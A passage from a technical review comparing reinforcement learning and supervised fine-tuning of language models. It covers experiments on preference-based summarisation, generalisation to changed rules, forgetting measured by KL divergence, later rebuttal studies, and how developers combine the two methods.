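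For any reward $r$, the best model in the second step of the RL route gives each output a probability of $e^{r(y)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the log-probabilities of the language models in the class. The best-fitting reward is then $\log p_{\hat\theta}(y\mid x)$, where $\hat\theta$ is the direct route's solution. Its exponential is $p_{\hat\theta}(y\mid x)$, which already sums to one, so RL returns the same model.

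This result assumes that both routes reach their optimum and that the reward model and the language model can represent the same functions. If a KL penalty replaces the entropy term, the language model must also be able to represent the best solution among all possible models. The result holds for any amount of preference data. Sampling doesn't help in this setting, because the reward model's scores for new outputs add no information about people's preferences beyond the choices it was trained on.

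The argument does not apply when a program checks the model's answers. For example, running new code against tests shows whether that code passes, which no training set contained. RL that uses this result as its reward can therefore learn from information that is unavailable to maximum likelihood on a fixed data set.

#### What happened in practice

Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models that had already undergone SFT. They used DPO for both routes to keep the optimiser the same. For the direct route, they trained the model on the human preferences. For the other, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same preferences ranked them, and the researchers applied DPO to the best and worst. The second route uses the model's own samples but not a policy gradient method like PPO, so the results apply to RL only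 in a broad sense.

With GPT-4o as the judge, summaries from the sampling route had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of preference data. Sampling also improved a model that had already been through DPO, without new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues then tested several possible reasons for the improvement.

| Possible reason for the lead | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
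| The sampling route stays closer to the starting model | Use the same penalty for both routes | The lead remained |
| More samples make the problem easier to optimise | Nearly triple the number of prompts | Almost no further gain |
| The reward model benefits from more varied data | Train everything on pairs of summaries from the SFT model alone | Sampling still improved the DPO model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text | Compare accuracy on familiar text | Reward models were already more accurate there |

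The last result still doesn't explain why the reward model should be more accurate when both models start from the same checkpoint and learn from the same data.

### Judging may be easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an output is often easier to learn than producing one. In their maze example, checking a route only requires knowing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. If training tends to find simple functions first, a reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data. RL then has to search only the language models that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than maximum likelihood searches.

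Their experiments with reward models of different sizes support this. When choosing the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the language model did about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Judging these summaries evidently required less capacity than writing them.

The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging an output is no easier than producing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, for which sampling improved the DPO model's win rate by at most about 1 point. They also tried replacing the preferences with ROUGE-L rankings. Sampling then brought no improvement, while another pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly. Predicting a summary's ROUGE-L score requires information about the reference summary, and a model with that information could generate the reference itself.

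Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out others. Two-word summaries also leave less room for improvement. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to learn to predict the score, whereas ordinary RL on ROUGE computes it exactly from the reference. The test therefore doesn't show that RL on the actual metric is useless, and earlier experiments found small gains from it after a warm start. The test does suggest that those gains are small because there is no easily learned rule, like the one that helps with human preferences, for matching one particular text.

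### Generalising to new rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compares PPO with further SFT from the same checkpoint, using equal computation, a control that earlier studies of RL after a warm start lacked. The checkpoint was a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. Training used compass directions, and the test used "left" and "right". Two further tests changed the images instead of the rules, using cards of a different colour and streets in other cities.

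| Test | Shared starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation in images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game, new card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

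RL improved every score, while further SFT lowered them all, in one case from 80.8% to 1.3%. That drop probably doesn't mean the model forgot how to navigate. A model that has learned to answer "northeast" every time will fail when the only valid answers are "left" and "right", even if it can still navigate.

The RL runs also let the model revise its answer several times after feedback from a checking program, and much of the improvement under new rules in the text version of the card game depended on these retries. With 10 rounds of checking, RL improved the score under the new card values by 6 points, but with a single round it gained only 0.5 points for the same amount of computation.

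Chu and colleagues also found that without initial SFT, every RL run on the card game failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling replies from which the program couldn't extract an answer. RL also failed to restore performance under the new rules when it started from a checkpoint that had been through too much SFT.

### Forgetting

RL may damage a model's other abilities less than SFT, even when both do equally well on a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. RL used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. SFT reached scores similar to RL's on the new tasks only with a large loss on the unrelated benchmarks,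 where RL left scores almost unchanged.

Their explanation is that RL tends to find a solution close to the starting model. Suppose a model must classify a handwritten digit as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity. For an image of an even digit, it gives "4" a probability of 0.3, "8" a probability of 0.1, and odd digits the remaining 0.6. RL with a pass/fail reward can remove the odd answers and keep the ratio between the even ones, giving 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is $\ln(1/0.4)\approx0.92$. If the references always use "8", SFT moves all the probability to "8", and the divergence is $\ln(1/0.1)\approx2.30$. Both methods produce a model that always answers correctly for this image, but SFT changes the model more.

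Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, policy gradient training with a pass/fail reward converges to the perfect solution with the smallest such divergence. In a version of the digit task, a curve based on the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models it explained 71%. (The best predictor was the divergence with the two models in the opposite order from the proof, but in the digit task both orders worked almost equally well.)

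The digit task also shows that SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels to minimize the divergence, SFT preserved more old ability than RL. Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained model gave about the same trade-off as RL. On the science questions, a simple form of REINFORCE trained only on correct samples behaved much like GRPO, so RL's advantage did not come from learning from mistakes. It depended on how close the training text was to what the model would have written itself.

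Bansal and colleagues found the same contrast in their own model. SFT on mathematics lowered the model's average score on six other benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, even when the training data included many solutions per problem, while RL left it almost unchanged.

Experiments that merge models give conflicting evidence on whether RL also avoids conflicts between tasks. Ren and colleagues combined the parameters of pairs of models trained for different tasks. With one standard method, the average score fell from 65.1 to 49.9 for SFT models but only from 72.2 to 67.1 for RL models. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) merged publicly available 7-billion-parameter models and found the opposite on GSM8K. Merging improved the SFT models and harmed the RL models. Their RL models came from independent projects, and training had changed different parameters in each, so the choice of models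 may explain the disagreement.

### When maximum likelihood catches up

Several later studies dispute that RL inherently generalises better than SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues did not train on long worked reasoning, and that another influential comparison used short training runs. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can generalise as well as RL, or better, when trained on suitable data.

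The most detailed challenge comes from Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems from *DAPO* and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve others in subjects such as science and planning. GRPO raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on the mathematics benchmarks and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the others.

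For SFT, Hou and colleagues used solutions written either by the RL-trained model or by a stronger model, Qwen3-14B. With one correct solution per problem, SFT reached 51.3 and 50.3 on mathematics, about the same as RL, but did worse on the general benchmarks. RL had an advantage in this comparison because it generated eight solutions per problem, so they increased the SFT data in stages.

| SFT data | Examples | General benchmarks, compared with RL |
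|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | About 15,000 | Worse |
| One for each problem solved during RL | About 10,000 | Worse, but better than the row above |
| As many correct solutions as RL produced | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many solutions as RL produced, right or wrong | About 138,000 | About equal |

With the largest data set, training on a mixture of 90% solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B beat RL on the general benchmarks. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. Larger sets contained more of these methods, and models trained on larger sets used the methods more often on general questions.

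But this result still required RL, because 90% of the best training data came from a model that RL had already improved. Like the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, the result suggests that RL's advantage comes mainly from the text it produces for training, and that a model can learn much the same thing from that text afterwards through maximum likelihood.

Some of the measured generalisation may also come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the SFT model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1%. Random guessing would give roughly 10%, so the test software probably failed to extract most of the SFT model's answers. Part of RL's gain over the base model may come from giving answers in a format the software could extract.

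RL can beat maximum likelihood even when the references come from a stronger model. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compared SFT on outputs from a 120-billion-parameter model with RL on judgements from a 20-billion-parameter one. The original model scored 87.6 on MATH-500, compared with 83.6 after SFT and 89.6 after RL. On AIME 2024, the scores were 35.7, 31.8 and 39.3 respectively. The smaller model was evidently a good enough judge. However, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites work in which small models learned to reason better from a stronger model's outputs than from RL. References from a stronger model are probably most useful when the model being trained is still weak at the task.

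### How developers combine the two methods

Most developers use both supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which maximizes likelihood, and RL. Jiang and colleagues surveyed applied studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that a growing share combined the two. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes SFT followed by RL as the dominant approach for models that reason at length.

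Recent evidence supports doing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before RL. Yan and colleagues had reported that LUFFY, which mixes demonstrations into RL, beat SFT followed by RL on mathematics. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that, with the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT followed by only 50 steps of RL beat LUFFY on benchmarks similar to the training data and matched it on others, using 55% as much computation. According to Bansal and colleagues, the paper warns that several studies of mixed methods used SFT baselines that scored lower than they should have.

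Mixing RL and SFT can still help if a model gets many attempts. At each step, Bansal and colleagues applied the average of an RL update and an SFT update. Of their methods that used one solution per problem, this one solved the most problems within 32 attempts, and it preserved the model's general abilities. But it scored lower on single attempts than RL or SFT alone.

Technical reports from 2026 show several ways to combine the methods:

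- *Solar Open Technical Report* describes SFT on worked reasoning, followed by RL. The SFT data include successful solutions from preliminary RL runs, so each method supplies material for the other.
- *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes a model for use on personal devices. SFT makes about one pass through each data set, partly to keep entropy from falling. Distillation from a teacher model comes next. RL then uses a mixture of reward models, checking programs and task results.
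- *Limite 1B* alternates between SFT and RL. Its developers found that SFT adds abilities but moves the model away from the behaviour it learned through RL, so they average the parameters from before and after SFT and continue from there.

None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, and the reports describe developers' choices without testing the alternatives in controlled experiments. Still, all three use maximum likelihood to introduce material the model might not produce on its own, and then RL to improve its output. Distillation in *Muse Glimmer 30B* trains the model on its own text, as RL does, but provides a target for every token, as maximum likelihood does.

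### How these rewards differ from BLEU and ROUGE

A pass/fail result from a checking program carries less information than a BLEU score, so more detailed feedback does not explain why checking programs succeed as rewards. If sparse feedback were the main problem, BLEU should be the easier reward to learn from.

A more important difference is whether a model's output can score higher than the reference. With BLEU and one reference per input, no output can, so the best RL can do on the training data is to write the reference, which maximum likelihood already trains the model to do. RL can still help the model choose between imperfect outputs or recover from its own mistakes. A reward model trained on human preferences, however, can rate a new summary above the one in the data set. A checking program can accept a solution that is shorter or clearer than the worked example, or one for a problem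 that has no worked example.

RL also has more to reinforce when the reward accepts many different outputs. Suppose a model can write 1,000 different correct solutions to a problem, each with probability 0.0001. If a program checks for correctness, the model succeeds 10% of the time. The model would succeed only about once in 10,000 attempts if the reward required an exact match to one reference solution. BLEU gives the other solutions partial credit, but it bases that credit on how closely their wording matches the reference, regardless of whether they are correct.

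Whether RL forgets less than maximum likelihood probably also depends on whether several answers are equally good. They were in the digit example, so RL could stay close to the starting model. If only the reference gets full marks, a model that reaches the highest possible score must write the reference, whichever method trained it. RL might still change the model less in practice, but mainly because it usually stops far short of that score.

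These differences are smaller when BLEU uses several good references and the starting model is already fluent. That may be why BLEU worked as a reward for Chang and colleagues. Learned translation metrics are closer to preference rewards, because a good translation can score highly without matching the reference's wording. RL with these metrics therefore has more opportunity to improve on the references, but also to exploit their errors.
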